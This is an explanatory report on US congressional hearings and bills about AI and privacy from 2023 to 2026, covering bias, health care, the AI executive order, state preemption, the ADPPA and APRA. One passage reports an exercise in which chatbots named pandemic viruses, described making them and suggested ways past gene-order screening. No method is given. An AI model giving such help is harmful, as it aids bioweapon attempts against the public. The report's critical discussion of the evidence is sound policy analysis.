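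Suppose a model is trained mostly on data from suburbs, where a provider's cable on the street usually means every house can get service. On a rural road, the cable may stop a mile short of the last farm. The model could mark that farm as connected, and the farm could lose its chance of a subsidy. Turner Lee was right about that use, and the harm would fall on the places the program was supposed to help.

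Lang's written testimony included a safer use of AI, which is to search satellite images for buildings missing from earlier maps. The software still makes mistakes, but officials can check a building against a photograph more easily than a provider's claim about service. AI could reasonably suggest places for people to inspect, as long as it didn't decide which ones get money.

Lang asked Congress to restore the FCC's authority to auction radio frequencies, fund research on testing AI, and give researchers access to shared computing power. Turner Lee wanted federal legislation on bias and privacy. She had also proposed spending some of the auction revenue on internet subsidies for poorer households, because the existing fund was due to run out in mid-2024.

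The leaders of both parties again called for a national privacy standard, and Lang supported one too, but she said a privacy law was "not the appropriate tool" for every harm from AI. ITI had objected to requirements to assess algorithms because they might have covered nearly all software and there were not yet agreed technical standards for judging bias. The trade group wanted the privacy law without some of its AI rules, which were much of what Pallone wanted from the bill.

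### Health care, November 29

Michael Schlosser of HCA Healthcare, a hospital company, described AI as a way to cut paperwork, while other witnesses focused on diagnosis and medical devices. In their December memo, committee staff cited an estimate that diagnostic errors harm more than 12 million Americans and add over $100 billion in unnecessary costs. Software was already helping doctors read medical images. The staff expected it to remain mainly an aid, because surveys had found doctors and patients reluctant to use tools that left no room for professional judgment.

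Paperwork looks like the safer place to start, because a person can read a draft before signing it. But a tired doctor may not read it closely, and a mistake in a patient's notes can mislead everyone who treats that patient later.

McMorris Rodgers raised a different concern, that quality-adjusted life years could enter the data sets behind AI systems and lead those systems to deny people care. A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, counts a year in full health as 1 and a year with an illness or disability as less. Suppose a $600,000 treatment gives each of two patients ten more years of life. The first patient is in full health, so the treatment provides 10 QALYs at $60,000 each. The second has a disability that gives each year a weight of 0.6, so it provides 6 QALYs at $100,000 each. An insurer that pays up to $80,000 per QALY would cover only the first patient.

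Defenders of quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) argue that a health system with limited money needs some way to compare treatments. Critics object that the measure values disabled people's lives less. An AI model trained on an insurer's past decisions could reproduce the effect of QALYs even if nobody gave it the formula, and a patient appealing a refusal might never learn that QALYs had played a part.

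The chair also used the hearing to promote the privacy bill. Hospitals and insurers already must follow a federal health privacy law, but most consumer health apps do not, so a national standard would have filled a gap. It would have done less about her own example, because an insurer can hold a patient's records lawfully and securely and still use a formula that counts against the patient. The ADPPA's ban on discriminatory uses of data was more relevant to that problem than its limits on collection.

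### Federal agencies, December 13

The three witnesses before the full committee all worked for the Biden administration, which had issued the 2023 AI executive order six weeks earlier. The order directed more than 50 federal entities to take over 100 actions on issues including security, civil rights and the government's own use of AI. The White House budget office had also proposed that agencies appoint chief AI officers, set up boards to oversee their AI systems and publish lists of their AI uses.

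Helena Fu represented the Energy Department, whose office for AI and other emerging technologies was one day old, according to the Washington Examiner's *Daily on Energy*. Members wanted to know how the department would use AI for national security, permitting and climate change. In *Testimony of Helena Fu* (2023), she named better cancer screening and advanced manufacturing among the possible benefits. Unlike most agencies, the department had laboratories that owned some of the world's most powerful computers and large scientific data sets.

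The Commerce Department, where Saif Khan worked, had the most contentious job under the order. It had to collect information from the developers of certain powerful models and define which models the requirement covered. Its standards agency also had to write guidance on testing generative AI and developing it securely.

Micky Tripathi came from the Department of Health and Human Services, which both regulated and used AI. It oversees drugs that companies develop with AI, and had announced a trial of software to find fraud in Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans. Such software looks for doctors whose bills differ from their colleagues'. The committee's staff warned that the software could put innocent doctors under investigation. A surgeon may, for example, perform one operation unusually often because they specialize in it.

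A panel of three administration officials could explain the order but was unlikely to challenge it. Republican members criticized it, as Lang had a month earlier.

### The dispute over the executive order

At the November 14 hearing, McMorris Rodgers faulted the order for not taking a "market-driven approach", according to Akin's *House Energy and Commerce Committee's Communications and Technology Subcommittee Holds Hearing* (2023). The argument for such an approach is that companies and their customers learn what works faster than agencies can write rules, and that early mandates can lock in the wrong methods. Lang gave the example of labeling AI-generated images and text. Engineers were still developing several ways to do it, so a law that required one of them might lock in the wrong one.

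Lang also gave the most detailed case against one-size-fits-all rules. Some policymakers wanted to treat all AI in critical infrastructure as high-risk, which would put a phone company's low-risk office software under the same rules as a system that keeps its network safe. Lang wanted the stricter rules to apply only to safety functions. The distinction is sensible, but it isn't much of a criticism of the order, which Lang herself described as taking a sector-specific approach.

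She objected more strongly to the new reporting duty. The order used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense, to make developers of the largest models disclose information to the government. Lang asked who at Commerce would collect it, why, and how they would protect trade secrets.

She also doubted that the computing power used to train a model was a good measure of its risk. The order initially set a threshold of 10^26 operations, and a much lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. The lower threshold supports Lang's point, since what a model learns can matter as much as its size. But a regulator has to decide which developers to question before anyone knows what their models can do, and companies can at least measure computing power in advance.

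Doris Matsui, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, welcomed the order as a way to gain the benefits of AI while managing its risks. She praised the order's transparency requirements for powerful models that could threaten national or economic security, its guidance on authenticating content to prevent fraud, and its measures against discrimination by algorithms. She wanted rules for all industries as well as specific ones for each. Her case is strongest where a customer can't judge a product's safety or where the harm falls on someone else. A tenant rejected by a landlord's screening software, for instance, never chose that software and can't switch to a competitor.

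Both parties had a reason to legislate, since Republicans wanted to replace the executive order and Democrats wanted to protect it from the next president. Congress passed no law that did either, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Representative Eric Burlison later called the revocation "the right call" in remarks that the House Oversight Committee published as *Burlison Opens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and American Prosperity*.

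### Severe risks from the most advanced models

The hearing papers contain little about AI causing mass casualties or escaping human control. Pallone worried that people would hand control of the grid to systems they didn't understand, not that a model would act against its operators. Turner Lee mentioned new attention to the danger that "frontier AI models", the most capable ones, could pose to public safety if left unchecked, but her example was deepfakes. Lang discussed the order's rules for powerful models mainly as a burden whose purpose the government had yet to explain.

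The December staff memo contains the fullest treatment, a short passage on biological weapons. It describes an exercise in which MIT students without science backgrounds used chatbots for an hour. The chatbots named four viruses that could cause a pandemic, described a way to make them and suggested how to get past the screening of orders for genetic material. The memo also cites an arms control group's conclusion that AI tools for medicine could already help bad actors generate weapons.

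The exercise was a reasonable warning but limited evidence. The memo doesn't compare the students with others who had only a search engine, so it doesn't show how much the chatbots added. Having a list of steps is also far from being able to carry them out in a laboratory. The exercise does show why a privacy law would do little to reduce this risk, since the dangerous information is about viruses rather than people. Of the six questions the staff suggested for the hearing, one covered benefits and risks in general and none mentioned biological weapons.

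## State laws, preemption and the fate of the privacy bills

Members of both parties wanted a national privacy law but disagreed about what should happen to existing state laws. By December 2023, twelve states had general privacy laws, or thirteen counting a Florida law aimed mainly at very large technology companies. Only four of these laws, those of California, Virginia, Colorado and Connecticut, were in force on the day of the full committee hearing.

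### The complaint about a patchwork

The majority staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee argued in their December memo that, without a national framework, the country had a patchwork of rules that could confuse consumers, leave gaps in protection, burden businesses and hamper "AI developers, innovators, and creators". Their footnote cites a tracker of state privacy legislation, which can show how many states have passed laws but not what the laws cost or whether they have slowed any AI project.

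The committee had heard the argument at greater length in April 2023, at the sixth of its privacy hearings. Gus Bilirakis called it the 36th hearing Congress had held on privacy and data security in five years, according to the committee's transcript, *Addressing America's Data Privacy Shortfalls* (2024). He warned that the landscape would only get more confusing as "50 different States" moved toward their own laws. Edward Britan, head of privacy at the software company Salesforce, said a person's level of privacy "should not depend on their ZIP Code", but he welcomed the state laws and wanted Congress to build on them. Amelia Vance, a specialist in children's privacy, said state efforts had mostly created confusion and hampered schools and parents trying to protect children online.

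Some of the problems described that day had little to do with state laws. Morgan Reed, who represents app developers, complained that some student data is opt-out under one law and opt-in under another, but both laws are federal. The gaps that members described, such as the one for health apps, were also in federal law, and state privacy laws narrow them. A shopper in Virginia does not need to know what Colorado requires, but a company that sells to people in both states does, and that burden is the strongest part of the complaint about differing state laws.

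Leibowitz told the October 18 hearing that some states were starting to look at AI in insurance, health care and employment, and at its use by government. He granted that states can be "laboratories of democracy" but thought a federal AI law "far preferable to a patchwork of state laws". There was hardly a patchwork yet, since Colorado didn't pass the first broad state law on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending until the following May. Leibowitz also had doubts about the best approach, which is a reason to let several states try different ones.

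Privacy laws and AI laws can regulate the same product differently. A privacy law limits what a tenant-screening company may collect about an applicant. An AI law can require the company to test its software for bias even if it collected every record lawfully. Evidence that state privacy laws are expensive is therefore weak evidence about the cost of state AI laws, and an argument for preempting one kind doesn't automatically apply to the other.

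### What would fifty laws cost?

The transcript of the April 2023 hearing lists *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (Castro, Dascoli and Diebold, 2022) among the documents members added to the record. It estimates that state privacy laws could cost businesses outside the states that passed them between $98 billion and $112 billion a year, including $20 billion to $23 billion for small businesses. Castro, Dascoli and Diebold worked for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favors a light federal law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) linked to the estimate in a statement on privacy and AI.

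Castro and colleagues began by counting the privacy restrictions that each state had passed since 2003, out of a list of 15. They then gave each state a score:

*Score for a state = its own restrictions + the sum, over all other states, of (that state's market share × its restrictions)*

The market share is a state's average share of national output in consumer products, consumer finance and advertising, so California's restrictions add much more to other states' scores than South Dakota's do. The researchers combined the scores with each industry's software spending per worker, a proxy for how heavily it relies on data. They then estimated how industry earnings changed as the combined index rose, and projected the result to a country in which all 50 states had their own laws.

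The formula measures the amount of privacy regulation and treats matching and conflicting state laws alike, which is odd for a study of a patchwork. If state A has five restrictions and state B, with 10 percent of the market, has none, A's score is 5. If B then passes five restrictions, A's score rises to 5.5, whether B's restrictions are identical to A's or conflict with them. The formula also gives every restriction the same weight, whether it requires a line in a privacy policy or a redesigned product.

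Castro and colleagues called the result a rough projection. The model also counts lost revenue as a cost even when the law was meant to stop the sales that produced it, such as a company's sales of its customers' location data.

ITIF's earlier paper, *The Costs of an Unnecessarily Stringent Federal Data Privacy Law* (2019), complicates the case for federal action. It estimated that a single federal law modeled on Europe's or California's would cost about $122 billion a year, or $483 per adult. This figure isn't directly comparable with the later one, which uses a different method and leaves out what companies pay under their own states' laws. But together they suggest that a law's strictness may matter as much as the number of laws. Castro and colleagues wanted Congress to avoid data minimization rules and a private right of action. The ADPPA had both, so their estimate is a better argument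 for a less strict law than for the committee's bill.

The country does not have fifty different state privacy laws either. Crenshaw (2026), a senior vice president at the US Chamber of Commerce, counted 20 states with comprehensive laws in January 2026, and by June supporters of a new federal bill were counting 22, which leaves 28 states with none. Crenshaw wrote that most of the 20 had followed a model that began in Virginia, and that California and Maryland were among the stricter exceptions. Johnson (2026), writing for ITIF, still thought the patchwork unworkable in the long term, but found that the state laws were alike on more significant points than they differed on.

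Even small differences between state laws can be expensive, because someone has to read each new law and check the company's systems against it. This is harder on small companies, which can't spread the cost over millions of customers as large ones can. Nobody at the hearings had a reliable figure for the cost.

### A ceiling, a bargain or a floor

The US Chamber of Commerce wants a federal law that fully displaces state privacy laws. The best argument for this is that a federal law that only sets a minimum might not simplify anything. If California can add to the federal rules, national companies still have to follow its additions, and many will apply them everywhere because running two systems costs more than running one. Voters in Ohio then live under rules made by legislators they can't vote out. Castro and colleagues estimated that $32 billion of the $78 billion annual cost of California's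 law would fall on businesses in other states.

But a federal ceiling would also remove state protections that Congress has failed to pass itself. Maryland, one of Crenshaw's exceptions, passed a privacy law in 2024 with a data minimization rule much like the ADPPA's. A weak federal law with full preemption would have replaced that rule with little protection for people in Maryland.

Leibowitz and the ADPPA's sponsors proposed that states give up much of their power over privacy in exchange for a strong federal law that covered everyone. Leibowitz told members that the bill's provisions were "stronger than any single state law". This was a good deal for people in the 38 states that had no general privacy law in 2023. It also seemed the only deal available, because Republicans would not accept a strong law without preemption, and Democrats insisted on strong protections in return. Leibowitz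 disclosed that he had co-chaired a coalition of companies and trade associations that supported federal privacy legislation, though he had since left it.

Krikorian wanted the ADPPA to be a "floor" and "not necessarily the 'ceiling'", because the technology changes every day. He spoke generally about what society should build on the bill and did not discuss how its preemption clause would stop states from building on it.

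In an August 2022 letter to House leaders, *H.R. 8152, The American Data Privacy and Protection Act*, the California Privacy Protection Agency opposed the bill for its "sweeping preemption". The agency feared losing most of its ability to protect Californians, even with the power to enforce the federal law. The law firm Orrick (2022) quoted the agency's complaint that the bill offered a "false choice" between federal rights and strong state ones. The agency said it could support a federal law that set a floor for privacy protections.

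Leibowitz thought the ADPPA was stronger than California's law, while California's privacy agency thought it was "substantively weaker". Each had a point, in that the bill went further on data minimization and discrimination but lacked some of California's rights over automated decisions. Castro and colleagues describe the California law as giving people the right to learn about the logic of those decisions and to opt out of them. The agency adopted detailed rules on automated decisions in 2025, after the federal bill had failed.

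Who can change the rules later matters more. In a February 2023 statement published in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Attorney General Bonta, Governor Newsom and CPPA File Letter Opposing Federal Privacy* (2023), the agency's director, Ashkan Soltani, warned that the ADPPA could stop both legislators and voters from responding to new technology. Frank Pallone's remarks at the April 2023 hearing support that warning, although he was arguing that Congress had to act. He listed the existing federal privacy laws, which date from 1974, 1996, 1999 and 2000, and said that "in internet years, these laws are dinosaurs." If Congress leaves its privacy laws alone for decades, a permanent ceiling on state protections would make the states wait too. Preemption that expires unless Congress renews it would be a safer compromise, because it would give companies one set of rules for a while and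 give Congress a deadline.

### Why the ADPPA never reached the floor

California's objection was unusually influential in 2022 because House Speaker Nancy Pelosi represented San Francisco, and the Speaker largely decides which bills get a vote. Pallone had hoped for a floor vote that September, but Pelosi said it was "imperative" that California keep "the nation's strongest privacy rights", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress mulls data privacy bill that would void California's tougher protections* (2022). She promised to work with Pallone on the state's concerns, but neither he nor his aides would say what compromise might satisfy both sides.

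The bill also had trouble in the Senate, where Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement provisions were too weak. Republicans won the House in November, and the bill expired with the old Congress in January 2023. At the AI hearings in autumn 2023, members praised the House committee's vote for the bill, which had failed mostly because of Democrats from two western states.

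### The American Privacy Rights Act

McMorris Rodgers announced in February 2024 that she would not run again, which gave her less than a year to pass a privacy law. On April 7 she and Cantwell released a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA). Cantwell's support removed one of the obstacles that had stopped the ADPPA.

The draft had most of the earlier bill's main features, including data minimization, a private right of action and preemption with a list of exceptions. It also had three sets of provisions on AI:

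- A ban like the ADPPA's on discriminatory uses of data, covering the "equal enjoyment of goods or services".
- Impact assessments and design evaluations of algorithms, much like those in the ADPPA.
- A right to opt out when a company used an algorithm to make or help make a consequential decision, such as one about housing, a job, credit or health care.

The new opt-out would have let a tenant tell a landlord not to let software decide on an application. The right would have been most useful if the landlord then had to review the application fairly rather than simply consider it last.

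The data and commerce subcommittee discussed the draft on April 17 at a hearing called "Legislative Solutions to Protect Kids Online and Ensure Americans' Data Privacy Rights". The day before, the California Privacy Protection Agency had sent the chairs a letter, *American Privacy Rights Act Discussion Draft* (2024). Preemption was no easier to settle than it had been two years earlier. California still wanted federal law to set a floor that states could exceed, while business groups objected to private lawsuits and thought the exceptions to preemption would let too many state laws survive.

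On May 23 the subcommittee held a markup, where members amend and vote on a bill. It approved a revised version of the bill by voice vote and sent it to the full committee. The new version added protections for children and kept the AI provisions.

The version that the committee's leaders released on June 20 dropped the ban on discriminatory uses of data, the assessments and the opt-out, apparently to win over Republicans who disliked them. Ordinary civil rights law would still have applied to a landlord who used biased software, but the developer would no longer have had to check the software for bias, and rental applicants could not have refused its use.

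Civil rights groups had accepted preemption partly because they would get these protections in return. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and dozens of other organizations now opposed the bill or asked the committee to postpone its vote. They had good reason to, because members had said for years that a privacy law would lay the foundation for AI rules, and the committee had just removed the parts of the bill that dealt most directly with AI.

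The deletions did not win over industry either. McMorris Rodgers formally introduced the bill late on June 25, two days before the full committee was due to vote on it. Advertising organizations and California's privacy agency opposed it, according to MediaPost's *California Agency Weighs In Against American Privacy Rights Act*. The agency repeated that states "should be able to build on top" of a federal law.

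Majority Leader Steve Scalise and other House Republican leaders opposed the APRA, in part because it would have let individuals sue companies. Their opposition was decisive because they wouldn't bring the bill to the floor even if the committee approved it. McMorris Rodgers cancelled the June 27 markup shortly before it was due to start, and Pallone blamed Republican leaders for interfering in the committee's work. The full committee never voted on the bill, and McMorris Rodgers left Congress in January 2025.

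The committee's leaders had tried to win Republican votes by giving up provisions that Democrats and civil rights groups valued, but the Republicans who controlled the floor were more concerned about lawsuits. Removing the private right of action might have satisfied them, but it would probably have lost the support of Cantwell, who had rejected the ADPPA over enforcement.

### Preemption without a privacy law

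The House's bipartisan AI task force was cautious about preemption in its December 2024 report. It noted that Congress could set a floor or a ceiling for state rules, and could displace state law on some AI questions but not others. It recommended studying the federal and state rules that already applied to AI in each sector, and did not endorse a general ban on state AI laws.

Brett Guthrie, the committee's new chair, started again on privacy in February 2025 with an all-Republican working group. He moved much faster on AI, and in May the committee added a provision to the Republican budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The House passed the bill on May 22 by a single vote.

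The ADPPA would have replaced state rules with federal ones, whereas the moratorium would have preempted state rules for ten years without replacing them. Its supporters could argue that Congress needed time to write a national standard, but ten years is a long time, and companies free of state rules would have had little reason to press for one.

Amba Kak testified before the committee again the day before the House vote, at a hearing where Democrats accused Republicans of killing the privacy bill. The accusation was fair about the APRA but incomplete about the ADPPA, because Pelosi had kept that bill off the floor. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the moratorium from the budget bill. Republican leaders looked for another way to pass a moratorium that autumn but failed. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws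 in court, though an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

House Republicans then returned to privacy with the SECURE Data Act. The renamed data and commerce subcommittee held a hearing on the bill on June 3, 2026. Its backers presented it as an American alternative to Europe's rules, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). "We're competing with China to innovate," Guthrie said, quoted in IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). The head of Kentucky's Chamber of Commerce told members that small businesses were struggling with the differences between state laws. According to Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*, supporters called the bill a sensible extension of those laws, while opponents thought it weak and too favorable to companies. The bill was a Republican proposal, whereas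 the ADPPA had the support of almost every Democrat on the committee.

The next day, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had co-chaired the House task force, and Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who had accused Republicans of killing privacy legislation, released a 269-page draft AI bill. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) calls it the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026. The draft would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

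Like the ADPPA, the draft offered federal duties in exchange for limits on the states, this time for AI. Those limits would expire after three years unless Congress acted again, which would address part of California's earlier objection. But if the audits didn't start quickly, companies could operate for much of that time under neither state nor federal rules.

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reported. A safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing than before to regulate AI development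 but did not expect them to do it quickly.
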